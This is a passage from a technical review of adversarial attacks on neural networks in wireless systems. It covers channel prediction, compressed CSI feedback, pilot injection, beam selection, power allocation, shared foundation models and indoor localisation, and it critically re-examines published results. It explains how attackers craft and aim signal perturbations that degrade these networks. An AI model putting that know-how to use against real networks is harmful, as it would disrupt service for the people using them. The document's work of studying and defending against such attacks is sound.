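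When a perturbation's strength is measured at the transmitter, its strength at the receiver also depends on geometry. In free space, an attacker at half the client's distance from the receiver gains 6 decibels without transmitting more power. When the strength is given relative to noise, its strength relative to the signal depends on reception quality. A perturbation as strong as the noise is 10 decibels below the signal in one of Kim and colleagues' main settings, but would be 20 decibels below it on a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels.

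Comparing an attack with random noise in the same experiment avoids some of these problems, provided that the two have equal power. Saini and colleagues matched the power, whereas Liu and colleagues gave RAFA and Gaussian noise the same cap on the largest amplitude. Gaussian noise has occasional high peaks, so if the highest has to fit under the cap, most values lie well below the cap. With 56 subcarriers, such noise would have roughly a fifth of the power of a perturbation that reached the cap on every subcarrier. Some of RAFA's advantage over noise may therefore come from using more power.

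## Channel prediction and channel feedback in multi-antenna systems

A base station in an FDD network can infer the downlink channel from the uplink or have the phone report it. An attacker can corrupt the inference by transmitting while the base station measures the phone's pilots. It can corrupt the report by interfering with it, or by transmitting earlier, while the phone measures the base station's pilots.

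### Inferring the downlink from the uplink

At frequency $f$, the channel to one antenna is a sum over the paths between the phone and that antenna:

$$h(f) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-j2\pi d_i f/c},$$

where $d_i$ is the length of path $i$, $\alpha_i$ describes its attenuation and $c$ is the speed of light. The lengths are the same in both bands and the attenuations nearly so. A base station that recovered both from the uplink could put the downlink frequency into the formula and get the downlink channel. Vasisht, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Eliminating Channel Feedback in Next-Generation Cellular Networks*, built a system on this principle that came within 0.7 decibels of the beamforming gain available from the true channel.

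The calculation is very sensitive to path length. At 3 gigahertz, a half-centimetre error in length shifts the phase by about 0.3 radians, which causes an error in the predicted channel equal to a tenth of the channel's energy. Cellular bands are too narrow for measuring lengths that precisely. *Enabling FDD Massive MIMO through Deep Learning-based Channel Prediction* (2019) was an early proposal to have a neural network learn the mapping from examples instead.

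FIRE, the system that RAFA attacks, also predicts the downlink channel directly, without first estimating the signal's paths. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) designed it to eliminate the phone's channel report. They estimated that a base station with 64 antennas and eight clients in moving cars would need 54 megabits per second of these reports to use a 10-megahertz channel, which carries between 2 and 70 megabits per second.

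FIRE first standardises the uplink measurement by scaling it to a fixed strength, expressing every antenna's phase relative to the first antenna's, and removing the phase slope that a detection delay creates across the subcarriers. Without the phase reference, prediction accuracy fell from 13.90 to 0.01 decibels. The phase reference also gives an attacker some leverage, because an injected signal that shifts the phase at the first antenna changes the reference for all the others.

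The standardised measurement $u$ then enters a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks with a small random step between them. The encoder turns $u$ into 50 means $\mu_j$ and 50 spreads $\sigma_j$. The system draws a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a bell curve for each pair and forms the code $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. The decoder turns the 50 code values into a prediction $\hat d$ of the downlink channel $d$. Training minimises

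$$\|\hat d - d\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\,|\,u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The term on the left is the prediction error. The term on the right, weighted by $\beta = 0.1$, measures how far the distribution of codes, $q(z\,|\,u)$, is from a standard normal distribution. The right-hand term encourages nearby codes to decode to similar channels, but it does not directly limit how far a small change in $u$ can move the code, so it is not a defence against a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

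FIRE reports accuracy as "channel SNR", which is the NMSE in decibels with its sign reversed. A channel SNR of 10 decibels means that the squared error is a tenth of the channel's energy. Despite its name, channel SNR does not measure how well the phone receives data.

### RAFA's test on FIRE

For their over-the-air test, Liu and colleagues gave FIRE deeper networks and trained it on measurements from their lab. The victim was a Wi-Fi router with four antennas, and the client and the attacker were software-defined radios with one antenna each. They ran five rounds at each of the 16 client positions. In each round, they used RAFA, Gaussian noise and an ordinary universal perturbation for 10 seconds each. This produced about 8,000 channel estimates per position for each method.

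Without an attack, the channel SNR on the test data was 17.8 decibels. With the perturbation capped at 20 per cent of the average channel amplitude, RAFA lowered the SNR by 4.06 decibels on average, and by at least 7.15 decibels in the worst tenth of cases. The average drop raised the prediction error from about 1.7 to 4.2 per cent of the channel's energy. Gaussian noise and the ordinary universal perturbation were each about half as effective as RAFA, although the noise probably had less power under the same cap.

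The ordinary universal perturbation had no advantage, which fits the ablation in the previous section. Without knowledge of the attacker's channel, RAFA's effect fell by 59.5 per cent, which leaves a drop of about 1.6 decibels, slightly less than random noise caused.

The neural network seems to have passed on about as much error as it received. At the 20 per cent cap, the perturbation reached the router with 4.7 per cent of the client's power. If the router had used the contaminated uplink measurement directly, as a base station can when both directions share a frequency, the error would have been about 4.7 per cent and the channel SNR about 13.3 decibels. Under attack, FIRE's channel SNR was 13.7 decibels. This comparison is rough because the first figure is based on an average power and the second is an average in decibels.

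Stronger perturbations may do disproportionately more damage. The average drop was 2.14 decibels when perturbations were capped at 15 per cent and 7.4 decibels when they were capped at 25 per cent. On these averages, the error that the attack added to the prediction grew about sevenfold, while enlarging a perturbation from 15 to 25 per cent increases its power only 2.8 times.

In the trace-driven black-box test, the surrogate from the same lab had four fewer layers than the target and different layer sizes. At a cap of 25 per cent, perturbations computed on it lowered the target's channel SNR by 5.7 decibels, half a decibel less than in the white-box version. Perturbations therefore transfer between networks of the same family, but the test did not cover a surrogate trained in another building, where the channels would also differ.

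### From channel error to data rate

Liu and colleagues translated the 4.06-decibel drop into a 26.85 per cent loss of spectral efficiency, the data rate per hertz of bandwidth. Gaussian noise cost 13.09 per cent. Shannon's formula gives the highest rate that a link with a given signal-to-noise ratio can support:

$$C = \log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}).$$

At 17.8 decibels this is 5.94 bits per second per hertz, and at 13.74 decibels it is 4.62, a loss of 22 per cent.

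The gap between 22 and 26.85 per cent has two likely causes. The formula above uses the average channel SNR, but individual estimates vary, and the same drop in decibels reduces the rate by a larger share when the starting SNR is lower. Starting from 15.8 decibels, which the rebuilt model achieved on its validation data, a drop of 4.06 decibels reduces the rate by 24 per cent. Real links also use a fixed list of modulation and coding schemes, so the rate changes in steps. Liu, Singh and colleagues used 5G's list when they evaluated FIRE. If the attack study did something similar, a small drop in SNR could push a link down a whole step.

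Both figures have a larger uncertainty because their calculation uses the channel's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in a formula that requires the data link's SNR. The relation between the two SNRs depends on how the base station uses the prediction.

Suppose it sends one beam to one client. Only the direction of the predicted channel matters, in the sense of the relative amplitudes and phases across the antennas. If $h$ is the true channel and $\hat h$ the prediction, the client receives the fraction

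$$\eta = \frac{|h^H \hat h|^2}{\|h\|^2\,\|\hat h\|^2}$$

of the power that a perfect prediction would deliver. An error with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the channel's energy can reduce $\eta$ to $1-\varepsilon$ at worst. For RAFA's average error of 4.2 per cent, the client loses at most 4.2 per cent of its power, or 0.19 decibels. On a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, this would lower the rate by less than 2 per cent.

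Errors in the predicted channels are more serious when the base station serves several clients at once on the same frequency. It then has to shape each client's signal to cancel out at all the other clients, and any prediction error leaves some interference. Liu, Singh and colleagues estimate that, with two antennas and two clients, a channel SNR of 10 decibels limits the ratio of signal to interference and noise to about 10 decibels, so treating channel SNR as link quality is reasonable in that case.

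Additional antennas weaken the connection between channel SNR and the ratio of signal to interference and noise. In FIRE's tests with eight antennas and two clients, the median ratio was 24.9 decibels, although the median channel SNR was just under 15. The router in the RAFA experiment had four antennas, so the loss of 26.85 per cent is an estimate for a demanding multi-user link. Liu and colleagues calculated it from the channel predictions without measuring any data transfer.

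### Compressed reports and the attack on CsiNet

Instead of inferring the channel, the base station can have the phone report it, and a neural network can compress the report. The phone first converts its channel estimate from antennas and subcarriers into angles and delays. Most of the energy then sits in a few entries, because the signal arrives from a limited number of directions and within a short time. CsiNet, an early compression network, keeps 32 delays for 32 antennas, which makes 1,024 complex numbers, or 2,048 real ones. Its encoder reduces these to a codeword of 64 to 512 numbers, depending on the compression ratio. Researchers train the encoder and decoder together as one network.

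In a digital system, a quantiser between the encoder and decoder rounds each number in the codeword to one of a few levels. With two bits per number and a range from −0.5 to 0.5, the levels are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Values of 0.20 and 0.24 both become 0.125, but 0.26 becomes 0.375. Rounding therefore removes some small changes and enlarges others.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, attacked a version of CsiNet without a quantiser. In this analogue scheme, the phone transmits the numbers in the codeword directly as signal amplitudes, and the attacker transmits at the same time. The researchers modelled the attack by placing an extra layer between encoder and decoder that adds a constant vector $p$ to every codeword $s$. They froze the rest of the network and trained this layer to maximise the reconstruction error,

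$$\max_p\; \mathbb E\,\big\|f_{\mathrm{dec}}(s+p) - H\big\|^2,$$

with a limit on the power of $p$ relative to the codeword's power. The result is a universal perturbation, since the same $p$ has to work for every channel $H$. It is also a digital attack. The study gives the attacker the decoder's weights and perfect knowledge of the attacker's own channel to the base station, so the vector arrives exactly as intended.

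For indoor channels, Liu, Guo and colleagues report that the attack raised the NMSE by 36.93 decibels, while Gaussian noise raised it by 8.78 decibels. Retraining CsiNet with random noise on the codewords made it resistant to Gaussian noise but much less resistant to the attack. A perturbation with a thousandth of the codeword's power still raised the NMSE by 8.94 decibels in a network trained with strong noise and by 14.03 decibels in one trained with weaker noise. Networks that compressed more were slightly more robust. The researchers suggest that the decoder in such a network depends more on what it learned in training and less on its input. Stronger compression also leaves a larger error without any attack, so there is less accuracy to lose.

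This attack depends heavily on the analogue transmission, because a decoder that receives amplitudes directly also receives every small change to them. In a digital report, the base station first decides whether each transmitted bit was a 0 or a 1. A perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power has about 3 per cent of its amplitude, normally far too little to change that decision. If the attacker uses enough power to flip bits, the error-detecting code detects the errors and the phone resends the report.

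However, a later paper by Zhu and colleagues, from August 2026, found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions it considered. Zhai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite this result and instead attack the phone's measurement of the downlink pilots. The feedback bits then arrive correctly but describe a corrupted measurement of the channel.

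### Pilot injection against a digital report

Zhai and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation where a 32-antenna base station serves a single-antenna phone at 2 gigahertz. The phone estimates the channel by the linear method described earlier, and a transformer network compresses the estimate to 104 two-bit numbers (208 bits). The attacker has the white-box knowledge described earlier, uses 32 antennas, and transmits in perfect synchrony with the pilots. The main test includes the strong direct path from the attacker to the phone.

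The results below are for a PSR of −4 decibels at the transmitters. The similarity column gives the average of $\eta$, the fraction of the ideal power that the resulting beam delivers.

| Injected signal | NMSE of the phone's estimate (dB) | NMSE of the base station's reconstruction (dB) | Similarity of direction | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.75 | −10.83 | 0.921 | 3.290 |
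| Gaussian noise, not aimed | −16.30 | −10.31 | 0.911 | 3.277 |
| Copy of the genuine pilots | −21.52 | −10.79 | 0.920 | 3.289 |
| Gaussian noise, aimed at the phone | −2.73 | −4.45 | 0.728 | 2.988 |
| Fixed pattern, optimised to corrupt the estimate | 5.63 | −1.82 | 0.570 | 2.662 |
| Fixed pattern, optimised to corrupt the reconstruction | 2.89 | 0.62 | 0.480 | 2.421 |
| Generated pattern, optimised to corrupt the reconstruction | 2.80 | 0.84 | 0.485 | 2.429 |

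Noise that is not aimed at the phone barely affects the reconstruction, partly because compression already causes a much larger error. The noise raises the error in the phone's estimate from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent of the channel's energy, but it raises the error after reconstruction only from 8.3 to 9.3 per cent.

Comparing this noise with the generated pattern overstates the value of optimising the pattern against the network. The base station sends the genuine pilots from one antenna per subcarrier, so they gain nothing from the size of its array. The attacker can transmit from all 32 antennas on every subcarrier, with phases that make the signals add up at the phone. The published settings imply that this multiplies the received energy by about 29. An attack transmitted with 40 per cent of the pilots' energy would then reach the phone with between 11 and 12 times their energy, a received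 PSR of almost +11 decibels. The received PSR in RAFA's test on FIRE was about −13 decibels.

Aimed noise is therefore the fairer comparison, and Zhai and colleagues report that its received energy was within about 0.1 decibels of the generated pattern's. The generated pattern and unaimed noise differ by 11.2 decibels in the reconstruction. Aiming accounts for about 5.9 decibels of that difference and optimising the pattern for about 5.3. The optimisation still matters a lot, but the signal that reaches the phone is not subtle, and the simulated phone has no gain control or power check that might react to it.

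The data rate also falls less than expected from the NMSE. Even with an NMSE above 0 decibels, it fell by only 26 per cent, from 3.290 to 2.429 bits per second per hertz. NMSE penalises errors of scale that do not affect the beam. For example, a reconstruction exactly twice the true channel has an NMSE of 0 decibels but still points the beam perfectly. With a similarity of 0.485, the attacked base station delivers nearly half of the ideal power, whereas a single antenna transmitting the same total power would deliver about a thirty-second of it. An attacker who transmits as much energy as the pilots lowers the rate further, to 1.684 bits per second per hertz.

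This rate loss is similar to the 26.85 per cent in the RAFA study, but the two figures measure different things. Zhai and colleagues calculated the rate of a single beam from its direction, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels for a perfect beam. Their figure excludes the airtime used by pilots and reports. It also doesn't cover a base station that serves several phones at once, where direction errors would cause interference as well.

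It is also unclear how much of the damage the learned compression caused. Under the generated pattern, the phone's own estimate had an NMSE of 2.80 decibels before compression, compared with 0.84 decibels for the decoder's output, so returning the full estimate would have given the base station a larger squared error. The study does not compare the network with a conventional report or give a similarity of direction for the phone's estimate, so replacing the network might or might not protect the beam. Retraining the network on attacked inputs recovered part of the loss, as it did for FIRE.

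### Why the largest estimation error is not the most harmful

In the table, the pattern optimised against the estimator causes the largest error in the phone, 5.63 decibels. The pattern optimised against the whole chain causes an error of only 2.89 decibels in the phone, yet it degrades the base station's reconstruction more than the first pattern does. Both are fixed patterns with the same energy limit, so the difference comes from what the attacker chose to maximise.

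As a simplified example, suppose the phone's estimate can contain two kinds of error, A and B, and the compression network passes on 20 per cent of the amplitude of A but 90 per cent of the amplitude of B. With the energy available, the attacker can create an A error of amplitude 3 or a B error of amplitude 2. At the phone, the A error has an energy of 9 and the B error an energy of 4. At the base station, the A error has an amplitude of 0.6 and an energy of 0.36, while the B error has an amplitude of 1.8 and an energy of 3.24. An attacker who maximises the error in the estimate would therefore choose A, although B causes the larger error in the reconstruction.

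A real network is not linear and can discard errors in further ways. With only 208 bits, the encoder has to favour patterns that were common among its training channels, and the decoder has learned to produce channels of the same kind. The network may therefore partly remove a large error that resembles no plausible channel. The quantiser also has a limited range, so once an error has pushed a number into the outermost level, a larger error in the same direction does not change the quantised value.

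A defender therefore cannot judge the danger from the accuracy of the phone's estimate alone. A change to the pilots or the estimator could reduce the average estimation error and still let through the errors to which the decoder is most sensitive.

### The importance of a direct path

The attack is much weaker when the attacker has no line of sight to the phone. Zhai and colleagues compared an attacker who knows only the statistics of the path to the phone with one who knows the exact channel. Both had a PSR of −4 decibels at the transmitter and were tested on the same ten simulated channels for each condition.

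| Attacker's path to the phone | Reconstruction NMSE, statistics only (dB) | Reconstruction NMSE, exact channel (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 dB stronger than the scattered paths | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| Direct path 4 dB stronger | −0.25 | 1.35 |
| No direct path | −8.59 | 1.27 |

When there was no direct path, an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics left the data rate at 3.223 bits per second per hertz, close to its level without an attack. An attacker who knew the exact channel reduced it to 2.320.

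The explanation lies mainly in the aiming. A direct path imposes a regular pattern of phases across the attacker's antennas, and the pattern stays the same from one simulated channel to the next. The attacker can compensate for it in advance so that the signals add up at the phone. If there are only scattered paths, the phases from the 32 antennas are random and independent. Write $G_b$ for the channel from the attacker's antenna $b$ on one subcarrier, $Z_b$ for the signal sent from that antenna and $\beta_A$ for the average power gain. The average received energy is then

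$$\mathbb E\,\Big|\sum_b G_b Z_b\Big|^2 = \beta_A \sum_b |Z_b|^2 .$$

It depends only on the total energy sent, so no choice of phases can raise it. The attacker loses the 29-fold gain from aiming and has to rely on the shape of the pattern alone. An attacker who knows the actual values of $G_b$ can align the signals again and restore the gain.

That knowledge would be hard to get in the FDD networks these reports are intended for, because the reciprocity that RAFA relied on does not hold between the uplink and downlink bands.

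In this simulation, even the attacker who has "only statistics" knows the direction and phase of the direct path, which both stay fixed. A 32-antenna array has a beam about three degrees wide, so the attacker must know fairly precisely where the phone is. At a distance of 50 metres, the beam is about 3 metres wide, and a person carrying the phone could walk out of it in a couple of seconds. Zhai and colleagues did test a generator trained for a weaker direct path than it later encountered. At a PSR of −2 decibels, it produced an NMSE of 2.04 decibels, compared with 2.83 for one trained on the right statistics. But this test changed only the relative strength of the direct path, not its direction or phase.

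## Beam selection, power allocation and models shared between tasks

The base station's beam usually weakens gradually as errors in the predicted or reported channel grow. Some networks instead pick a beam from a fixed list without estimating the channel. A small disturbance then either has no effect or sends the signal in another direction.

### Choosing a beam from a few measurements

At millimetre-wave frequencies, roughly 30 to 300 gigahertz, signals lose so much power over distance and through obstacles that a base station has to concentrate its energy in a narrow beam. It chooses from a codebook, a list of beams in different directions. In a conventional sweep, the base station sends a pilot signal through every beam in turn, the phone measures how strongly each one arrives, and they use the strongest. The sweep takes one time slot per beam, and the base station has to repeat it as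 the phone moves.

A neural network can make the choice from fewer measurements. If $h$ is the channel from the base station's antennas to the phone and $w_y$ holds the antenna weights of beam $y$, the best beam is

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\, |h^H w_y|^2 .$$

The network reads the received power of $M$ beams, scores each of the $N$ beams in the codebook, and picks the highest. This can work because every beam leaks some energy sideways, so a phone in a given direction receives a characteristic mix of strong and weak readings. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, select the most informative readings first. In their simulation this cut the number of measured beams by 89.8 per cent compared with a full sweep and by 59.4 per cent compared with an ordinary learned selector. These percentages would fit measuring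 13 beams, compared with 128 for the full sweep and 32 for the ordinary selector.

A learned beam selector saves time but has a smaller safety margin than a full sweep. To mislead a full sweep, an attacker has to make a wrong beam's reading the largest, so the injected signal must arrive about as strongly as the genuine one. With a learned selector, the attacker only has to change the readings enough to give a wrong beam the highest score. Suppose the network gives beam 7 a score of 2.1 and beam 19 a score of 2.0. Lowering the first score by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 switches the choice. If 24 beams cover a full circle, the signal now leaves in the opposite direction. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it penalises choosing the opposite beam no more than choosing one next to the right beam.

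The signal loss from a wrong beam choice depends on where the phone is. A common approximation for the loss in decibels is $12(\theta/\theta_{3})^2$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the centre of the beam and $\theta_3$ is the beam's width between its half-power points. With beams 15 degrees wide and 15 degrees apart, a phone at the centre of one beam loses 12 decibels if the base station uses the neighbouring beam, which leaves a sixteenth of the power. A phone halfway between the two receives both equally, so it loses nothing from the wrong choice. Further from the chosen beam, only side lobes and reflections reach the phone, and the link may fail. Cellular systems have recovery procedures for failed beams, so a single wrong choice may cause a delay rather than a lost connection.

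### Attacks on beam prediction

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction*, attacked a neural network that reads 12 signal strengths and picks one of 24 beams, each about 15 degrees wide. They simulated a million phone positions in a 50-by-50-metre square with the base station in the middle and an unobstructed path to every phone. The attacker knows the network's weights and the phone's exact readings. The basic attack moves the readings along the gradient and searches for the smallest step that changes the chosen beam. A second version targets the worst beam, then the second worst, and so on through the $k$ worst.

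At perturbation-to-signal ratios between −40 and −20 decibels, measured in received power, the basic attack lowered accuracy significantly, and by much more than Gaussian noise or noise spread equally over the beams. At high ratios, the noise was about as harmful as the attack. The second version of the attack worked better when the attacker knew the true ranking of all 24 beams than when the attacker took the ranking from the network's scores, because the network was trained only to find the best beam. Kim and colleagues infer that the weaker beams reduce the data rate, but they plot only classification accuracy.

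Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who transmits a signal, but they tested the attack by changing the readings digitally. A perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 decibels, spread evenly, raises or lowers each reading by 1 per cent, or about 0.04 decibels. They note that typical hardware cannot resolve some of the fluctuations that fooled the network, and they present this as a sign of how effective the attack is. It is also a reason to doubt the attack, because a receiver that cannot resolve a change will not pass it on to the model. The attack would be more plausible if most of the change fell on weak beams, because putting the whole perturbation on a beam that carries 1 per cent of the total power would double that beam's reading.

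The readings are also powers, which limits what a transmitter can do to them. If the genuine signal arrives with amplitude $a$ and the injected one with amplitude $b$ and relative phase $\phi$, the reading becomes

$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\phi .$$

With $b = 0.1a$, an attacker who controls the phase can set the reading anywhere between 81 and 121 per cent of its true value. Without that control, an attacker raises the reading by 1 per cent on average and cannot reliably lower it, which a gradient attack usually requires for some readings. However, the beams occupy separate time slots, so an attacker who can follow the slots can choose a different power for each one.

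Catak, Catak and Moldsvor (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G*, attacked a different kind of beam predictor. Several base stations receive a phone's uplink pilots and pass them to a central network, which estimates the data rate that each beam would achieve. The data came from DeepMIMO, a public dataset generator that traces simulated rays through a model of two crossing streets, and the training set had 35,000 examples. A digital white-box attack with the fast gradient sign method changed each input value by 0.01 to 0.1. The mean squared error rose about 40-fold, from 0.00021 to 0.00843. (The paper prints these two figures with their labels swapped.)

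The 40-fold increase is in mean squared error. The typical error is the square root of that, and it rises only from about 0.014 to 0.092 on an output that can range from −1 to 1. If the network rates the best beam at 0.8 and the next at 0.5, an error of 0.09 in each leaves the order unchanged. If the ratings are 0.80 and 0.75, the order may change, but the second beam is nearly as good. Catak and colleagues do not report how often the chosen beam changed or what happened to the data rate, and they did not test random noise of the same size.

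In a follow-up paper, *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models*, Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022) found that the undefended network was also vulnerable to three iterative attacks. They say the attacker would send malicious pilot signals, but their formula adds the perturbation directly to the model's input, without modelling the channel between the attacker and the base station.

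One experiment, in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), did report a data rate. It used an antenna with 16 beam directions and a phone that moved or rotated. A network trained by reinforcement learning chose the next beam from a sequence of past measurements. Interference designed with the fast gradient sign method cut the rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, a loss of 27 per cent. The radios were real, but it is safer not to count this as an over-the-air attack, because the method computes a change to the network's input. In the study's four other fields, which include weather forecasting and fluid dynamics, the researchers added that change directly to the data. Using past measurements raises a separate concern, since one false reading can influence several decisions before it drops out of the sequence.

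Evidence on the adversarial robustness of millimetre-wave beam prediction has grown slowly since 2021. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues cite only three earlier studies, and their own attacks are also simulated. Meanwhile, 3GPP has added beam prediction to the 5G specifications.

### Power allocation with a limit

A base station that serves several users at once has to divide its transmit power among them. More power for one user means more interference for the others, including those in neighbouring cells. For user $k$ in cell $j$, the ratio of signal to interference and noise is

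$$\gamma_{jk} = \frac{\rho_{jk}\, a_{jk}}{\sum_{l,i} \rho_{li}\, b_{lijk} + \sigma^2},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the user's power, $a_{jk}$ the average gain of the user's own signal, $b_{lijk}$ the gain with which the signal for user $i$ in cell $l$ interferes, and $\sigma^2$ the noise. One common goal is to maximise the product of all these ratios, which prevents the system from starving any user, while the powers in each cell add up to no more than a fixed limit. Solving this exactly takes time. Average gains depend largely on where the users are, so a network can learn to go straight from positions to powers.

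Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, attacked two power-allocation networks from earlier work by other researchers. The simulated system has four cells, each 250 metres square, with 100 antennas, five users and a limit of 500 milliwatts per cell. Each network takes the two coordinates of all 20 users as input, 40 numbers in total. It outputs the five powers in one cell and their sum, but its design does not force the sum to stay below the limit. The attacker shifts every user's coordinates slightly in whichever direction increases the total power. An attack succeeds if the total exceeds 500 milliwatts, which makes the allocation infeasible.

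The table shows the share of 500 initially feasible test cases that became infeasible under projected gradient descent, the strongest of three digital white-box attacks, and under random shifts of the same size. Maximal-ratio precoding gives each user the strongest possible signal, while M-MMSE precoding also suppresses interference between users and cells.

| Precoding | Network's parameters | Shift of each user (cm) | Infeasible, random shift (%) | Infeasible, attack (%) |
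|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal-ratio | 6,981 | 42.4 | 2 | 46 |
| Maximal-ratio | 6,981 | 56.5 | 5 | 67 |
| Maximal-ratio | 202,373 | 14.1 | 4 | 47 |
| Maximal-ratio | 202,373 | 28.2 | 9 | 85 |
| M-MMSE | 6,981 | 28.2 | 7 | 63 |
| M-MMSE | 202,373 | 28.2 | 8 | 90 |

The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 86 per cent, although its results section reports 90.

Perturbations computed on the small network transferred to the large one only in some cases. With maximal-ratio precoding, adversarial shifts of 28.2 centimetres made 25 per cent of allocations infeasible, compared with 9 per cent for random shifts. With M-MMSE precoding, both figures were 9 per cent, and larger shifts gave the attacker no real advantage either.

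All of these attacks require the users' current positions. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement with universal perturbations. It reports success rates of up to 60 per cent with white-box access and up to 40 per cent without it.

Manoj and colleagues describe an infeasible output as a complete collapse of the system, which overstates the harm. Raising every power in all four cells by the same factor improves every user's ratio, because the noise stays the same. The best allocation therefore uses the full 500 milliwatts in at least one cell, so the neural network has to predict totals close to the limit, where even a slight overestimate counts as infeasible. The base station can easily correct the total by scaling the powers down. If the neural network returns 110 milliwatts for each of five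 users, multiplying by 10/11 reduces the total from 550 to 500 without changing the users' shares. The remaining damage would be a poor division of power between users, which a count of infeasible outputs doesn't measure.

### Could a radio signal shift the positions?

Manoj and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spoof satellite navigation signals, but they did not test this. It would be difficult because the attack needs a particular shift for each of 20 users, but receivers that lock on to the same counterfeit signals all compute the same position. The attacker would therefore need a separate signal for each phone, accurate to a few tens of centimetres.

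Satellite positioning on a phone is routinely wrong by several metres, which is a bigger problem for the model than the attack is. Random shifts of 56.5 centimetres made 22 per cent of the large network's allocations infeasible with maximal-ratio precoding. If an operator gave the model ordinary satellite positions, it would probably fail often even without an attacker, and the operator would have to retrain it on inaccurate positions or build in the power limit. Either change would alter the model that the attack was designed for.

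Radio manipulation is more plausible if the network locates the phones from their signals, or if the allocator uses measured channel gains instead of positions. Pilot injection can change a measured gain directly. The percentages above describe shifts in coordinates, so they do not apply to changes in measured gains.

### One network for many tasks

The large shared networks described earlier are known as wireless foundation models. They usually learn without labels, for example by filling in parts of a channel measurement that were hidden during training. Engineers then often add a small output network, called a head, for each task. *Large Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives savings in storage and computation as one reason for sharing a model this way.

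If $g$ is the shared network and $q_t$ the head for task $t$, the output is $q_t(g(x))$. An attacker who knows $g$ can look for a perturbation that moves its internal representation as far as possible,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| ,$$

without knowing any of the heads or the correct answers. If an operator builds on a publicly released model, the attacker already has $g$ and needs no surrogate. Since many tasks can share $g$, as Khan and colleagues describe in their survey of wireless foundation models, one perturbation might affect several of them at once.

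Sharing a network between tasks does not guarantee that a manipulated signal will harm all of them. Each head uses only some of the information in the representation, so a large change in the representation can leave a task unharmed if its head does not depend on the direction of that change. Fine-tuning for a task also changes the shared network $g$. The tasks must also use the same measurement. A signal that corrupts an uplink pilot could affect a beam head and a localisation head that both use that pilot, but it would not affect a model in the phone that uses the downlink.

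There is some measured evidence from a small radio classifier. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) tests a network trained on two tasks together, using a single perturbation built from both losses:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(0.5\,\nabla_x L_1 + 0.5\,\nabla_x L_2\big).$$

The attack was highly effective and did considerably more damage than Gaussian noise as the PSR increased. However, it used the losses of both tasks, which someone attacking a foundation model may not have. When the tasks' gradients have opposite signs, a perturbation that harms one task can also help the other. For example, if the gradients at one input value are $+3$ for the first task and $-1$ for the second, the formula raises that value, which hurts the first task and slightly helps the second.

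The closest results for foundation models come from computer vision. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at a shared model's internal representation and attention mechanism disrupted various tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a frozen image model with separate heads for classifying images and outlining objects. The system performed well under blurring, flipping and compression, but failed under attacks designed for each task that typically changed pixels by 1 per cent of the brightness range. These experiments show that sharing a model can spread an error between tasks, but a radio attacker has much less control over the input than an image attacker, who can set every pixel.

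No comparable experiment on a wireless foundation model appears to have been published by October 2026, although a recent preprint may have been missed. The surveys mostly discuss other kinds of robustness. *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) calls for tests in new surroundings, with different antennas or under different interference. *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Farzanullah and colleagues, 2026) discusses hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. The vision results suggest that a model could pass both kinds of test and still be easy to attack.

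There is also little reason to expect size alone to make a model more robust. Manoj and colleagues found their larger network more vulnerable to the iterative attacks. In digital tests on Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that a simple network often withstood attacks better than deeper ones. Both studies used models trained for a single task, so they don't show whether pre-training on much more varied data would change the result.

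## Neural indoor localisation under injected signals

Localisation networks take the same kind of channel measurements as the models that predict channels and choose beams, but their errors are measured in metres. An outsider can corrupt these measurements by transmitting over another device's pilot, as in the attacks described so far. The device being located can also alter its own pilot, perhaps because its owner wants to use a restricted network or avoid tracking. This is much easier than interfering from outside, because the perturbation leaves the same antenna at the same time as the pilot.

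### How DLoc turns channels into a position

DLoc, the localisation system that RAFA attacks, comes from *Deep Learning based Wireless Localization for Indoor Navigation* (2020). It learns from channel measurements that a robot records at known positions while mapping the building. The original dataset has more than 100,000 points from two spaces totalling 2,000 square feet (about 186 square metres). The paper claims an 80 per cent improvement over the best earlier Wi-Fi methods in both median and 90th-percentile error.

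Four access points at fixed positions, each with four antennas, receive the same packet from the device. Each access point estimates the channel, so the system has CSI from 16 antennas.

Each access point's CSI then becomes a heatmap of the floor, which shows how well the measurement fits a signal from each point. The angle comes from the phase differences between antennas. If two antennas are a distance $d$ apart and the signal arrives at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, it travels $d\sin\theta$ further to one of them, and the phases differ by

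$$\Delta\phi = \frac{2\pi d \sin\theta}{\lambda},$$

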